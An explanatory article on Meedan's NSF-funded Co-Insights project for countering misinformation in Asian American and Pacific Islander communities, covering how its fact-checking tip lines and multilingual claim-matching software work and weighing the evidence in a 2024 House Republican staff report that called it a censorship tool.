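# Meedan's Co-Insights project and the 2024 House report that called it a censorship tool

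## What was Co-Insights, and who paid for it?

Co-Insights was a 2021–2024 research project on misinformation in Asian American and Pacific Islander (AAPI) communities in the United States. Meedan, a technology nonprofit in San Francisco, led the project. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research in most fields outside medicine, provided $5.75 million. Meedan and its partners worked on tip lines, which are messaging-app accounts where people can forward a doubtful message and get a fact-check or other context. They also worked on software that detects whether a new message repeats a claim somebody has already checked.

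In February 2024, an interim report by Republican staff in the House of Representatives presented Co-Insights as one of four AI censorship tools that the NSF had funded. Meedan describes it as an opt-in service for people who want context. The staff worked for the House Judiciary Committee and one of its panels, the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. The House created this panel, led by Republican Jim Jordan, in January 2023 to investigate alleged abuses of federal power against citizens. The report gives only the Republican majority's view. A day after its release, three Democrats on the House Science Committee accused Jordan of intimidating scientists, in a statement that Rep. Valerie Foushee's office published as *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024).

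### Meedan and the need it named

Meedan has worked with newsrooms and civic groups since 2006. According to Meedan, its founder, Ed Bice, was still chief executive in 2024; in September 2025 it introduced Dima Saber as the incoming executive director. Its best-known product is Check, open-source software that fact-checking groups use to run tip lines. Journalists used Check in Electionland, a joint verification project during the 2016 US elections, and in Verificado, a similar project for Mexico's 2018 elections. *Misinformation Mitigation Praxis*, a short paper by three of the project's investigators (Hale, Garimella and Dori-Hacohen, 2024), reports that more than 50 organisations ran tip lines on Meedan's system by 2024 and that over 230,000 people a year used them. For 2025, Meedan's *Check* lists 58 tip lines, 34 languages and dialects, and 143,631 users.

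Co-Insights started with working software and added a focus on communities that, in Meedan's view, existing fact-checkers were missing. In its award abstract for the project, the NSF calls AAPI communities "dramatically underserved" by current efforts against misinformation. It attributes this to the variety of languages, the use of alternative platforms, and a limited understanding of the social issues that affect the many groups under that label. For example, an English-language fact-check of a public Facebook post does little for someone who reads Vietnamese or Tamil and gets the same rumour in a private WhatsApp group.

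The team formed in 2021, after a year of harassment and hate crimes against Asian Americans. Jonathan Corpus Ong, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one of the co-principal investigators, tied the work to the tragedies behind the #StopAAPIHate movement. In UMass Amherst's *Zuckerman, O’Connor, Colleagues to Study Racially Targeted Misinformation* (2021), Ong said that the project was looking closely at the appeal of "right-wing ideology" to Asian Americans, and at the chance that it could radicalise some of them. The NSF's abstract mentions misleading narratives, stereotypes and patterns of deception, but no party or ideology. Still, anyone who suspects the project of a political slant can point to Ong's statement.

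To design the tools, the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews with AAPI community organisations, fact-checkers, academics and platforms, according to *Co·Insights*, Meedan's page for the project. Such interviews can show what a community group wants from a tool and why it does not use existing ones, but not how much false material reaches AAPI users or how much harm it does. That is hard to measure when people talk on encrypted apps. Meedan's *FACT CHAMP*, the first announcement of the project, described earlier WhatsApp research by one of Meedan's partners as among the few studies of encrypted platforms at scale.

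In the project's first year, the team found that misleading claims often share common themes and stereotypes. It therefore decided to organise its work around these recurring misleading themes, which it called misinformation narratives, so that explainers could be ready before the next version of a claim spread widely.

### Who did what

Scott Hale, Meedan's director of research and an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, led the research as principal investigator. The university partners divided the rest of the work roughly by discipline.

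Ong's group at UMass Amherst took on the ethnography and the research with prospective users. Ethan Zuckerman, also at UMass Amherst, was to handle outreach to community leaders, technologists and journalists, while Brendan O'Connor and Wayne Xu were to help develop algorithms for detecting hate speech. Shiri Dori-Hacohen ran a laboratory at the University of Connecticut that studied threats to the online information ecosystem, and she had worked on detecting controversy by computer. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University was the partner who had researched WhatsApp. The University of Colorado Boulder was not listed as a partner in the 2021 announcement but had joined by the second phase.

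The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania took part in Co-Insights, as did FactCheck.org, the fact-checking site that Annenberg's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, founded in 2003 with the reporter Brooks Jackson. Jamieson was a co-principal investigator. Annenberg contributed experience with the project's method of sorting claims by theme and preparing answers in advance, which its researchers had already tried on misinformation about infectious disease.

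The only company in the project was AuCoDe. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *APPC in New Collaboration to Counter Misinformation Online* gives its full name as Automated Controversy Detection. The start-up worked on software that searches public web content for disputed topics that fact-checkers may want to examine. Dori-Hacohen had founded it and led it for more than five years, and Keen Sung, its vice president of research and development, was another co-principal investigator. AuCoDe closed in 2023. It was already missing from the list of partners in Meedan's *Co·Insights* (2023), the notice for a public talk that May.

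Meedan's 2021 announcement promised close work with leaders in AAPI communities but listed no community organisation among the partners. The second announcement, Meedan's *Co·Insights wins $5m from the National Science Foundation*, lists four, and these are the groups that people in the communities would actually deal with:

- Piyaoba, whose name means "let's fact-check it" in Mandarin, publishes alerts and fact-checks for Chinese Americans. It belongs to Chinese for Affirmative Action, a founding partner of Stop AAPI Hate.
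- Tayo is a project of the Filipino Young Leaders Program. It collects data on Filipino American communities and publishes fact-checks, and by 2024 it had run a tip line for more than three years.
- Viet Fact Check is a non-partisan network of volunteers who write in English and Vietnamese.
- DesiFacts, a project of the nonprofit Indian American Impact, checks claims that go viral on WhatsApp and publishes in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and English.

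These are small operations. Chinese for Affirmative Action had three full-time and 15 part-time staff in 2024, and Viet Fact Check relied on volunteers. Groups this small cannot answer every forwarded message by hand, which largely explains why they would want software that recognises claims they have already dealt with.

### The money

The NSF paid for all this through its Convergence Accelerator, a programme that it launched in 2019 to turn basic research into usable products quickly. Each year the programme picked a few topics, or tracks, after taking suggestions from outside and holding workshops on them. Every team had to work across disciplines and sectors, and to take a course in user research, prototyping and pitching. (The NSF has since moved on to a similar scheme, the Tech Accelerator, which it launched in 2026 and which Toolbox Dialogue Initiative Center's *Team Science Curriculum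 and Facilitation* compares to the earlier programme.)

The NSF chose two tracks for 2021. Track E dealt with the ocean economy. In its call for proposals, the NSF (2021) said Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems", would produce tools, techniques and teaching materials to "support increased citizen trust in public information of all sorts", and gave health, climate and news as examples.

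The NSF paid teams in two phases. In the first, a team could receive up to $750,000 over twelve months, with nine months for the course and a proof of concept and three for presenting the result. The NSF announced 28 winning teams, 16 in Track E and 12 in Track F, and a total of $21 million. At $750,000 each, the Track F teams account for $9 million. House staff wrote in the February 2024 report that Track F alone had 24 teams and received the whole $21 million, which does not match the NSF's list.

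Only teams from the first phase could apply for the second. Applicants had to submit a 24-month work plan and pitch it to a review panel. They could also show their prototypes at a virtual exhibition, NSF's *Convergence Accelerator Expo 2022* (2022). A successful team could receive up to $5 million, with no more than $3 million in the first year. Under the call, NSF staff would meet each team about four times a year, and second-year funding depended on a review of the first year.

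Six of the twelve Track F teams advanced to a second round of funding and received about $5 million each, or about $30 million together, which brought the track's total to about $39 million. One of them, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was building Course Correct, a dashboard that helps journalists find and correct false claims on social media. Washington State University's *Team earns $5 million grant to develop tool to identify misinformation* (2022) records the same two steps of funding, $750,000 and then $5 million.

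Meedan's two awards come to $5.75 million, the figure that Hale and colleagues also give. InfluenceWatch's *Meedan, Inc*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site with figures from tax filings, puts Meedan's revenue from all sources at $5.4 million in 2021 and $5.8 million in 2022. The NSF awards were therefore worth about a year's income, spread over three years. Part of the money went to UMass Amherst, whose share of the first phase was $129,000, about a sixth.

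The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Meedan first approaches the NSF |
| March 2021 | The NSF publishes its call for Track F |
| 14 June 2021 | First-phase proposals fall due |
| 15 September 2021 | Date of Meedan's contract with the NSF |
| 25 May 2022 | Second-phase proposals fall due |
| June 2022 | Meedan renames the project Co-Insights |
| 27–28 July 2022 | The NSF holds its exhibition of the teams' work |
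| 17 October 2022 | Meedan announces the $5 million award |

Meedan first approached the NSF ten months before the agency issued a call for proposals. The NSF took outside suggestions before choosing a track, so early contact was not odd in itself.

The project was called FACT CHAMP until June 2022. Meedan expanded FACT as "Fact-checker, Academic, and Community Collaboration Tools" and CHAMP as "Combating Hate, Abuse, and Misinformation with Minority-led Partnerships". The NSF's list of winners has "Activist, and Academia" instead of "Academic, and Community". Both names refer to the same project under the same principal investigator.

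### A grant or a contract?

The NSF lists the award as a research and development contract, number 49100421C0035, and Hale and colleagues also call it a contract. Meedan and Annenberg both called it a "grant" when they announced it in 2021, as did House staff in the February 2024 report.

The most likely explanation is how the NSF advertised the money. It published the 2021 call in two versions. One was an ordinary solicitation, under which winners would receive a grant for the first phase and a cooperative agreement for the second. The other was a Broad Agency Announcement, an open invitation for research proposals that the NSF issued through its contracting office. SAM Daily's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Broad Agency Announcement* (2021) reproduces the procurement notice. The NSF said it ran the two side by side to attract more proposals from applicants outside universities.

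It was unclear which version of the call a nonprofit should answer. In the solicitation, the NSF told nonprofits to use the solicitation and directed companies to the Broad Agency Announcement. But Clarkson University's *Accelerating Research into Practice*, in its summary of the call, lists the Announcement as "recommended for industry, non-profits, and other submitters". A nonprofit that followed this advice would have applied through the contracting office and presumably received a contract.

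Other awards in Track F support this reading and show that Meedan's form of award was not unusual within the track. Hacks/Hackers, a nonprofit with a project on vaccine hesitancy, also held a research and development contract, number 49100421C0037, and NSF (2022) filed that award sheet under a title that includes the abbreviation "BAA". NSF (2021) shows that the contract numbered between Meedan's and that one, 49100421C0036, belongs to a University of Washington team, so even a university could receive a contract. All three are dated 15 September 2021.

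The contract number and the 2021 date also appear on Meedan's award sheet for the second phase, which suggests that the NSF extended the original contract instead of writing a new one. The sums, $750,000 and then $5 million, are the maximums that the NSF set in the solicitation for grants and cooperative agreements, so they are the same whether the award is called a contract or a grant.

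## How did the tip lines and the matching software work?

The tip line, the central part of Co-Insights, was older than the project. In 2019, two years before the NSF contract, the Indian media start-up PROTO used Meedan's Check software to run the first official fact-checking tip line on WhatsApp. The Co-Insights team wanted to offer the same service through AAPI groups and add tools that would find misleading claims before any user asked about them. The tip line and its matching software have been used in practice and tested in published work, but the added tools exist mostly as plans and prototypes.

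### From a forwarded message to a reply

A person who doubts a message can forward it to a fact-checking group's account. According to Meedan, its Check software now works on WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber, and its matching tools handle images, audio and video as well as text.

The software compares the new message with those the group has already dealt with. If a close match has a fact-check attached, the software sends that fact-check back at once. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, show a demonstration in which a user asks about alkaline foods and Covid-19 and immediately gets a stored answer. Someone at the fact-checking group wrote that answer earlier, so nobody there has to read the question before the user gets a reply. Shliselberg, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *SynDy*, report that Meedan's software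 matched 43,000 claims to existing fact-checks in this way in 2022.

*Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) describes the system at a time when more than 12 organisations used it. The software grouped two text messages automatically if their similarity score was above 0.95. It suggested weaker matches for fact-checkers to confirm or reject, and fact-checkers could also add matches by hand.

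If the software finds no match for a message, the message waits for a fact-checker. Fact-checkers choose which claims to take up, look for evidence from sources such as government portals, academics and doctors, and write a verdict, which the software then sends to whoever asked. Shahi and Hale measured the wait at six Indian organisations around the state elections of 2021. The average was 2.92 days, and fact-checkers dealt with about 94% of the claims within four days, though a few took weeks. The study covered only tips that fact-checkers had processed, so these figures leave out any message that never got an answer.

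Fact-checkers gave no verdict on 384 of the 580 tips in the study, about two thirds. They marked these as out of scope, inconclusive or in need of more information. One was from a user who asked for the capital of India. Of the remaining tips, they rated 105 false, 33 partly false and 58 true.

The software checks whether two messages make the same claim, and fact-checkers decide everything else, including which claims deserve attention, which sources to trust and what the verdict is. A bad match sends the user an irrelevant article, and if the fact-checkers get a verdict wrong, the software sends it to everyone who asks about that claim. A tip line can't remove or label the original message, which stays in the chat where the user found it.

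### How the software recognises a claim

Kazemi and colleagues define claim matching as identifying pairs of messages "containing claims that can be served with one fact-check". Messages with similar wording may still need separate fact-checks. In one of their examples, a warning about a fake picture of Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, is almost identical to a warning about a fake picture of the cricketer Virat Kohli, but they don't match because the pictures have to be checked separately. Two long messages about barbershops spreading the coronavirus do match, even though they are worded differently, because one fact-check covers both.

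To get past the wording, an embedding model (a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text) turns each message into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software measures how similar the directions of two vectors *a* and *b* are by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

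The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software treats the pair as a match. Matching is quick even with a large archive, because the software computes each stored vector once and then searches an index.

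This example and its scores are invented. A user forwards a Tamil message claiming that hot lemon water every morning prevents flu. The group has three English fact-checks on file.

| Stored fact-check | Score | Same claim? | Match at 0.95? | Match at 0.90? | Match at 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot lemon water does not prevent flu | 0.96 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hot lemon water does not cure cancer | 0.91 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
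| The flu vaccine does not give people flu | 0.86 | No | No | No | Yes |

At 0.95 the software finds only the right fact-check. At 0.90 one of its two matches is false, and at 0.85 two of three are. A system that replies with just the best match would still get this case right at all three thresholds. But if nobody had written the right fact-check yet, the top row would be missing. The message would then wait for a fact-checker at 0.95, while at 0.90 the user would get an article about cancer. A threshold of 0.97 would be too high, because the software would miss the correct fact-check and somebody might do the same work twice.

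The Tamil message can match an English text because of how Kazemi and colleagues trained their model. They took a good English embedding model as the "teacher" and a multilingual model as the "student", and gave them English sentences (*s*) with translations (*t*). Over each batch *B* of such pairs, training minimised

(1/|*B*|) Σ [(*M*_T(*s*) − *M*_S(*s*))² + (*M*_T(*s*) − *M*_S(*t*))²]

where *M*_T and *M*_S are the vectors that the teacher and the student produce. The sum is small only if the student places both the English sentence and its translation close to where the teacher places the English sentence. A sentence and its translation therefore end up near each other. The researchers did this for English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil.

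### How well did it match?

For the test, annotators judged 2,343 pairs of messages and fact-checks, each in a single language. The researchers then looked for the threshold that gave the best F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches the software finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| Language | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
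| English | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| All five together | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The new model was a clear improvement on two general-purpose multilingual models, which scored only 0.55 and 0.58 on all five languages together. No single threshold suits every language. The working system's threshold of 0.95 was very cautious for English. In Tamil, one of the languages in which DesiFacts publishes, the software made many errors even at its best setting. Of 89 errors that the researchers examined, 65 were missed matches and 24 were false matches. In 16 of the false matches, the two messages shared some claims but not others.

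The team also trained a classifier that used the vectors themselves and the lengths of the texts, and it reached an F1 of 0.885. That score is not comparable with the 0.73, because the researchers tested the classifier on a set in which half the pairs were true matches, while in the original data the share ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the language. False matches lower F1 less in a balanced set.

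A more serious gap is that the data had too few correct pairs of a social media message and a fact-check to measure how well the software connects the two, which is the step that a user sees. The researchers argued that nearly every fact-check starts from a post, so matching the new message to the old post is enough. This is reasonable for a group that keeps the original posts, but less so for one that borrows fact-checks from elsewhere.

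Evidence for matching across languages was preliminary. The team grouped 37,823 different text messages from the 2019 Indian tip line at a threshold of 0.90, and hired a journalist to inspect samples from the 559 groups with at least five messages. The samples from 137 groups were in more than one language, and the journalist found the same claim across languages in 132 of those groups. Few of these matches were wrong, but the inspection could not show how many matches the software missed.

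*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later, much larger test, a competition in which teams searched up to 272,447 fact-checked claims for ones that fitted a given post. A system succeeded if at least one of its ten results was correct. The best one succeeded for 96% of posts when post and claim were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. A standard multilingual model, without further training, reached 86% and 64%. Many of the cross-language test posts were in Hindi, with smaller numbers in Bengali, Urdu and Chinese, which is encouraging for some of the Co-Insights partners, but none were in Vietnamese. A fact-checker can pick the right claim from a list of ten, but these success rates are little guide to how often an automatic reply would be correct.

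A shortage of data doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between languages. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 languages and concluded that searching across languages has characteristics of its own. Two other projects focus on grouping all versions of a claim rather than finding one fact-check. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan and Míguez, 2025) published groups of matching claims in 86 languages. *Claim2Vec* (2026) introduced the first multilingual embedding model made specifically for fact-checked claims. It learned from pairs of matching claims, whereas Meedan's 2021 model learned from sentences and their translations, which are examples of text with the same meaning but don't show whether one fact-check would work for two claims.

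### What encryption leaves in view

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read it, and the company, Meedan and fact-checking groups cannot. A tip line receives a message only when someone in the chat chooses to forward it, so better matching software does not give it more messages to check. The tip line cannot see the rest of the conversation or how many people have seen the rumour. Whoever wrote the message may never learn that it was forwarded.

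The messages people send to a tip line could easily miss what most people see. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2019 Indian tip line with more than 5,000 large "public" WhatsApp groups on politics, which researchers had monitored over the same period. Of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tip line. The figure for text messages was a modest 23%, but published Indian fact-checks from the period matched only 12 of 119 widely shared text claims. About 80% of the most shared tenth of images appeared on the tip line before they appeared in the groups.

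These results come from a heavily advertised tip line that received 157,995 messages in four months around a national election. A network of volunteers serving Vietnamese Americans could not count on similar conditions, and the researchers doubted whether the pattern would hold in less eventful periods. Several of them worked for Meedan and disclosed this.

In the same study, among items that appeared both on the tip line and in the groups, 38.9% of the image shares and 32% of the text shares in the groups came after someone had sent the item to the tip line. Kazemi and colleagues argued that a mechanism to flag such items and stop their spread could have prevented those later shares. They suggested that, besides answering questions, tip lines could help platforms build a list of digital fingerprints, which an app would check on the user's own phone, leaving the encryption intact. Whether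 this amounts to a warning or a block depends on what the app does when it finds a match, and Kazemi and colleagues mention both alerts and stopping the spread.

The Omidyar Network and other funders paid for that work, which came out before the NSF contract. Meedan later described Co-Insights in similar terms, writing that its approach could move practice away from content moderation and towards something like email spam detection or local antivirus software. Neither Shliselberg and colleagues nor Hale and colleagues list a filter of this kind among the project's tools.

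### Looking for claims before anyone asked

A tip line is always somewhat late, since a user has to see a rumour before reporting it. From the start, Meedan planned a second source that did not depend on users. In 2021 it announced that the team would prototype controversy detection to help "identify and triage potential misinformation". A year later it wrote that it would crawl (automatically collect) "AAPI-specific content", then detect controversy and match similar claims. Community leaders and fact-checkers were to use the findings to prepare better responses.

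The tip lines are opt-in, and so are the explainers that people look up. Meedan describes all the tools this way, but the crawling is not opt-in, because it collects public posts from people who have not agreed to take part. House staff later drew on the project's crawling figures.

Controversy is also only a rough guide to falsehood, because people argue fiercely over true statements, and a false rumour can pass through a like-minded group without objection. A controversy detector can help fact-checkers decide where to look, but not who is right. Neither announcement explains how the models detected disputes or how accurate they were. AuCoDe, the partner that specialised in the technique, closed partway through the second phase, and Hale and colleagues do not mention controversy detection among the lessons they planned to present in 2024. The announcements show that the project intended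 to run such a service for the community groups, but not that it had one working.

Sorting claims into misinformation narratives was a separate step that could use material from the crawler or the tip lines. Under the plan, experts would draw up a taxonomy of the narratives and write an explainer for each. Software would assign each new claim to a narrative, and a user who asked about the claim could get the explainer even if nobody had checked that particular claim.

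In 2022 Meedan wrote that its team had already built software that accurately mapped claims to Annenberg's taxonomy for infectious disease. The project's researchers were more cautious two years later. Shliselberg and colleagues left matching claims to narrative themes for future work, and their picture of a dashboard with a "Narrative Category" column is a mock-up. Hale and colleagues listed delivering explainers through claim matching as an open problem. Most likely, the method worked on a familiar medical subject but did not yet work on the themes that mattered to the AAPI groups.

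Small groups rarely have enough labelled examples to train software on their own subjects, so SynDy uses a large language model to produce them. Given a topic, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests keywords, which the program combines into searches of a social network (Reddit, in the experiments). The language model then extracts the topic and the claim from each post, and generates related claims that support or undermine the original. A smaller model, cheap enough for a group to run itself, is trained on this data. No step requires the software to judge whether a claim is true.

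The team tested the method on existing public datasets, none of which came from the AAPI tip lines. For claim matching, they used a measure that rewards correct results near the top of a list. The smaller model scored 0.824 without special training and 0.927 after training on machine-made labels, the same as with labels written by people. In sorting posts by topic, machine-made labels led to a lower score than human ones on one dataset (0.702 against 0.753) and a higher score on another (0.828 against 0.800). The researchers left work across languages for later, although the variety of languages was a main reason for the project. In mid-2024, they wrote that SynDy was "being integrated" into Meedan's tip lines and "will also be integrated" into the Co-Insights toolkit.

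The partner groups had said they wanted ready-made explainers on three topics: the green card backlog, affirmative action, and "zero-dollar shopping", a phrase Chinese speakers use for looting and shoplifting. People say both true and false things about all three. A program that sorts posts by topic would group an accurate complaint about the green card backlog with an invented rule about who may apply, and only a fact-checker could separate them.

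## What did the House report say about Co-Insights, and what does its evidence show?

House staff built the February 2024 report around the argument that software could censor online speech without the limit on how many posts people can read in a day. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024), they wrote that AI could watch far more of what people post than "even the largest team of 'disinformation' bureaucrats and researchers". They warned of a censorship regime that could be "instantaneous and largely invisible to its victims". About five of the 79 pages in the House Judiciary Committee's *The weaponization of the National Science Foundation* (2024) deal with Meedan.

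Meedan shared the premise about labour. According to the abstract on Meedan's award sheet, one of the project's guiding principles was to use computing to "scale up manual efforts by domain experts". The dispute is over what the software would do at that scale and whom it would affect.

Conservative outlets had criticised the NSF's misinformation grants before House staff did. RealClearInvestigations' *National Science Foundation Spent $5.7M to Combat Disinformation* (2023) credited Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, with uncovering the two awards behind Wisconsin's Course Correct. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the NSF had granted nearly $40 million to "misinformation" projects since the start of the Biden administration, a figure it took from the Foundation for Freedom Online. The Blaze's *Tech nonprofit's 'fact-checker,' 'misinformation tiplines'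 project received $5.7M from federal government* summarises the Daily Caller's article on Meedan's award. That coverage drew on spending data and Meedan's website. House staff had better material, including Meedan's pitch slides and an email from its research director to the NSF.

The documents concern four activities that House staff treated as parts of one censorship effort: giving context to people who ask for it, monitoring public posts, choosing what counts as misinformation, and removing posts. These activities affect different people. A tip line user can ignore a bad answer. A blogger may never know that a crawler read their blog, but readers can still find it. Labeling an opinion as misinformation can be unfair to the person who wrote it, even if the post stays up. Removal is the only one of the four that keeps other people from reading the post. The evidence on Meedan is much stronger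 for some of these activities than for others.

### Offering context

Meedan began applying to the NSF in 2021 with a letter of intent. In its application, it cited its relationships with WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, and proposed to work proactively to "identify and limit susceptibility to misinformation" and to pseudoscience online. House staff used this as evidence that the NSF was paying for a censorship tool.

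Susceptibility, though, is a trait of readers. A fact-checker can reduce it by explaining what is wrong with a rumour, without removing the rumour, and the tip lines worked this way. The reference to three messaging companies also sounds more alarming than it should, because a tip line on an encrypted app receives only what users forward to it.

The word "proactively" is harder to fit with a service that waits for questions. Meedan used similar language in public when it announced the second award. To prepare explainers in advance, the team had to decide which subjects would need them and look for material that nobody had sent in. So the application describes more than a tip line, and the critics have a better case about the additional parts.

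The labour limit still partly applies to a tip line, because a fact-checker has to write each answer before the software can repeat it.

### Monitoring public posts

In its pitch slides, Meedan told the NSF that it was using AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and media articles a day and was mining data from major social media platforms. Of the report's evidence, these slides best fit the House staff's thesis. The daily figure equals almost nine articles a second, far more than any fact-checking group could read by hand.

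The figure of 750,000 articles a day is hard to reconcile with Meedan's public description of the plan, which was to crawl "AAPI-specific content". It seems unlikely that so many articles dealt with Asian American and Pacific Islander communities. The figure was probably the total intake of a general-purpose crawler, from which the project would select relevant articles. It also comes from a sales pitch, so it is better evidence of what the team said it could do than of a service that the community groups were using.

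Meedan's application described the purpose of the search as "controversy detection identifying possible content for fact-checking". The output was therefore a list of articles for fact-checkers to consider, and it had to be short. Flagging just one article in a thousand would have produced 750 a day, far too many for a volunteer network such as Viet Fact Check.

Search engines and media-monitoring companies crawl the same kind of public pages, and crawling a page does not restrict it. It is still reasonable to object that a federal agency was paying for this part of the project. Some people may write less freely if they think a government-funded program is scanning their posts for disputed opinions, even if nobody ever takes a post down. Meedan's description of its tools as opt-in does not answer this objection, because the people who wrote those blogs and articles did not opt in to anything.

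### Choosing what counts as misinformation

The slides also listed examples of misinformation narratives that Meedan meant to track. One was "undermining trust in mainstream media", illustrated by criticism of the New York Times for "ignoring Black-on-Asian hate crimes". Others were fearmongering and anti-Black narratives, glorifying vigilantism, and weakening political participation. House staff took the list as a record of what Meedan considered misinformation.

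This exhibit is the strongest evidence against Meedan's account. "Undermining trust" describes an effect a statement can have on its audience, whether or not the statement is true. An accurate report of a newspaper's errors can undermine trust in the newspaper. "Weakening political participation" also covers true statements, since a false polling date would do it, but so would an accurate remark that one vote rarely decides an election. The complaint about the New York Times is partly factual, since anyone can count the paper's articles on such crimes, and partly a matter of opinion about how many would have been enough.

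Under the project's design, fact-checkers would still examine individual claims, so Meedan's defenders could argue that a narrative is only a way to group them. A good explainer on this subject might tell a reader which attacks the newspaper covered and what the crime figures show. But the project deliberately shifted attention away from individual claims. The abstract on its award sheet describes a model that "addresses entire categories of harmful information". Someone who forwarded an accurate complaint about press coverage might therefore get an answer written for a misleading one.

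The choice of examples also reflects an aim beyond accuracy. On its project page, Meedan writes that it is "fostering interracial solidarities, greater understanding, and better democracy". Given that aim, it makes sense that Meedan would prioritise a story setting Asian Americans against Black Americans. This is a political and moral goal, though many people would share it, and false rumours about crime between ethnic groups can get people hurt. The goal influenced which statements the team saw as a problem. House staff were right that this involved judging viewpoints, but a slide with a few examples cannot show how fact-checkers would have treated a particular claim.

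### Removing posts

The exhibit that comes closest to showing content removal is an email that Scott Hale sent in November 2022 to Michael Pozmantier, the NSF's programme director for Track F. House staff described Co-Insights as part of a larger, long-term goal, and used the email to show what that goal was. According to their summary, reproduced in The Epoch Times' *How the Government Used ‘Track F’ to Fund Censorship Tools* (2024), in Hale's "dream world" Big Tech would collect all the censored content so that "disinformation" researchers could use it to create "automated detection" and "censor any similar speech automatically".

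In the words The Washington Times quotes, Hale imagined something more limited, a "data enclave" that would securely store material social media platforms had removed. Researchers could run programs on it to get aggregate results and "benchmark different automated detection approaches without ever having direct access to the data".

The summary differs from the email in three ways. House staff introduced the word "censored." They also introduced the idea of automatically censoring similar speech, which does not appear in the quoted passages. And they wrote of creating detection methods, while the email refers to benchmarking them, which means measuring how well they work. The Washington Times also wrongly described a network with "full access" to the removed data, just before quoting Hale's condition that researchers would have no direct access.

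Even on the softer reading, the research could help platforms remove more posts, because people run benchmarks largely to build better detectors. Hale evidently wanted research on automated detection to advance, and in the quoted passages he did not object to platforms removing content. But a store of removed posts would also let outsiders check what platforms had taken down and how often they were wrong, which people worried about censorship might welcome. The email describes a wish, and doesn't show that anyone built the enclave or that the NSF was paying Meedan to deliver it.

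House staff also pointed to a slide in which Meedan valued the "content moderation solutions market" at $10 billion in 2022. Such estimates were normal in this programme, since the NSF taught the teams to pitch and expected products that could survive without its money. The slide lists no platform that had bought Co-Insights or agreed to buy it. But by choosing to present this market, Meedan told a funder that the project belonged at least partly to an industry that it elsewhere said it wanted to move away from.

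None of the exhibits on Meedan identifies a post that a platform removed, labelled or demoted because of Co-Insights. House staff accordingly worded their main charge as a forecast about how others might use the tools, writing that the projects "threaten to help create" a censorship regime that "could" impede people's rights. The best support for that forecast comes from a different proposal.

### WiseDex, and Meedan's part in it

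WiseDex, the University of Michigan's project in Track F, was another of the four tools in the February 2024 report. In their second-phase proposal, *WiseDex*, Resnick and Berinsky set out to help platforms enforce their own rules on misinformation by finding more of the posts that broke them. Like Meedan, they were concerned about languages other than English. They cited a sample in which Facebook had failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English and 70% of the misinformation in Spanish.

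In the planned process, paid workers would collect fact-checks and suspicious posts and turn them into specific claims, such as that Covid vaccines suppress the immune system. An expert would assemble the evidence for and against each claim, and a jury of laypeople would decide whether it was misleading and how much harm it could do. Other workers would then find search terms for the claim in several languages. A platform's staff could run those searches, review the results and apply the platform's chosen penalty, such as a warning label, a lower position in the feed or removal. When talking to people in the industry, the team called the idea "GIFCT for misinfo", after a shared database of digital fingerprints that platforms use to detect terrorist images and videos.

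The proposal lists Hale as senior personnel. He was to handle the intake of fact-checks and user tips, and to supervise the development of research prototypes across the project. Meedan would supply fact-checks from more than 40 sources. Its similarity-matching system would help workers group posts that made the same claim. The type of software that finds an answer for a tip line user would therefore also help prepare a platform's searches.

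Meedan was also to build a way for fact-checking organisations to share tip line data with WiseDex, which would have connected the first of the four activities to the last. A user might forward a message to find out whether it was true. The fact-checking group could pass it on, a worker could draw a claim from it, and a platform could eventually remove other people's posts that made the same claim. Resnick and Berinsky call the users' tips "opt-in", but they let the organisations decide whether to share the data, and a user who opts in to receiving context may not have agreed to have her message shared.

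WiseDex also illustrates the House staff's labour argument better than Co-Insights does. The team expected to profile at least 400 claims in the first year and another 1,000 in the second, so how quickly claims entered the database would still depend on human judgement. But once a claim was in the database, a platform could search for it in any number of posts.

WiseDex is not proof of what Co-Insights did. The WiseDex proposal does not mention the AAPI groups, and the first claims were to be in English and Spanish. House staff list only the first-phase award of $750,000 for Michigan, which suggests that the NSF turned down the second-phase proposal. The intended customers were private platforms, and the proposal is about decisions that platforms make under their own policies. The Washington Times also describes the pitch this way, although The Epoch Times writes that the Michigan team offered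 to let the government "externalize the difficult responsibility of censorship". WiseDex does show that Meedan was willing to put its software and its research director to work on enforcement, so its statement about moving away from content moderation did not apply to all its work.

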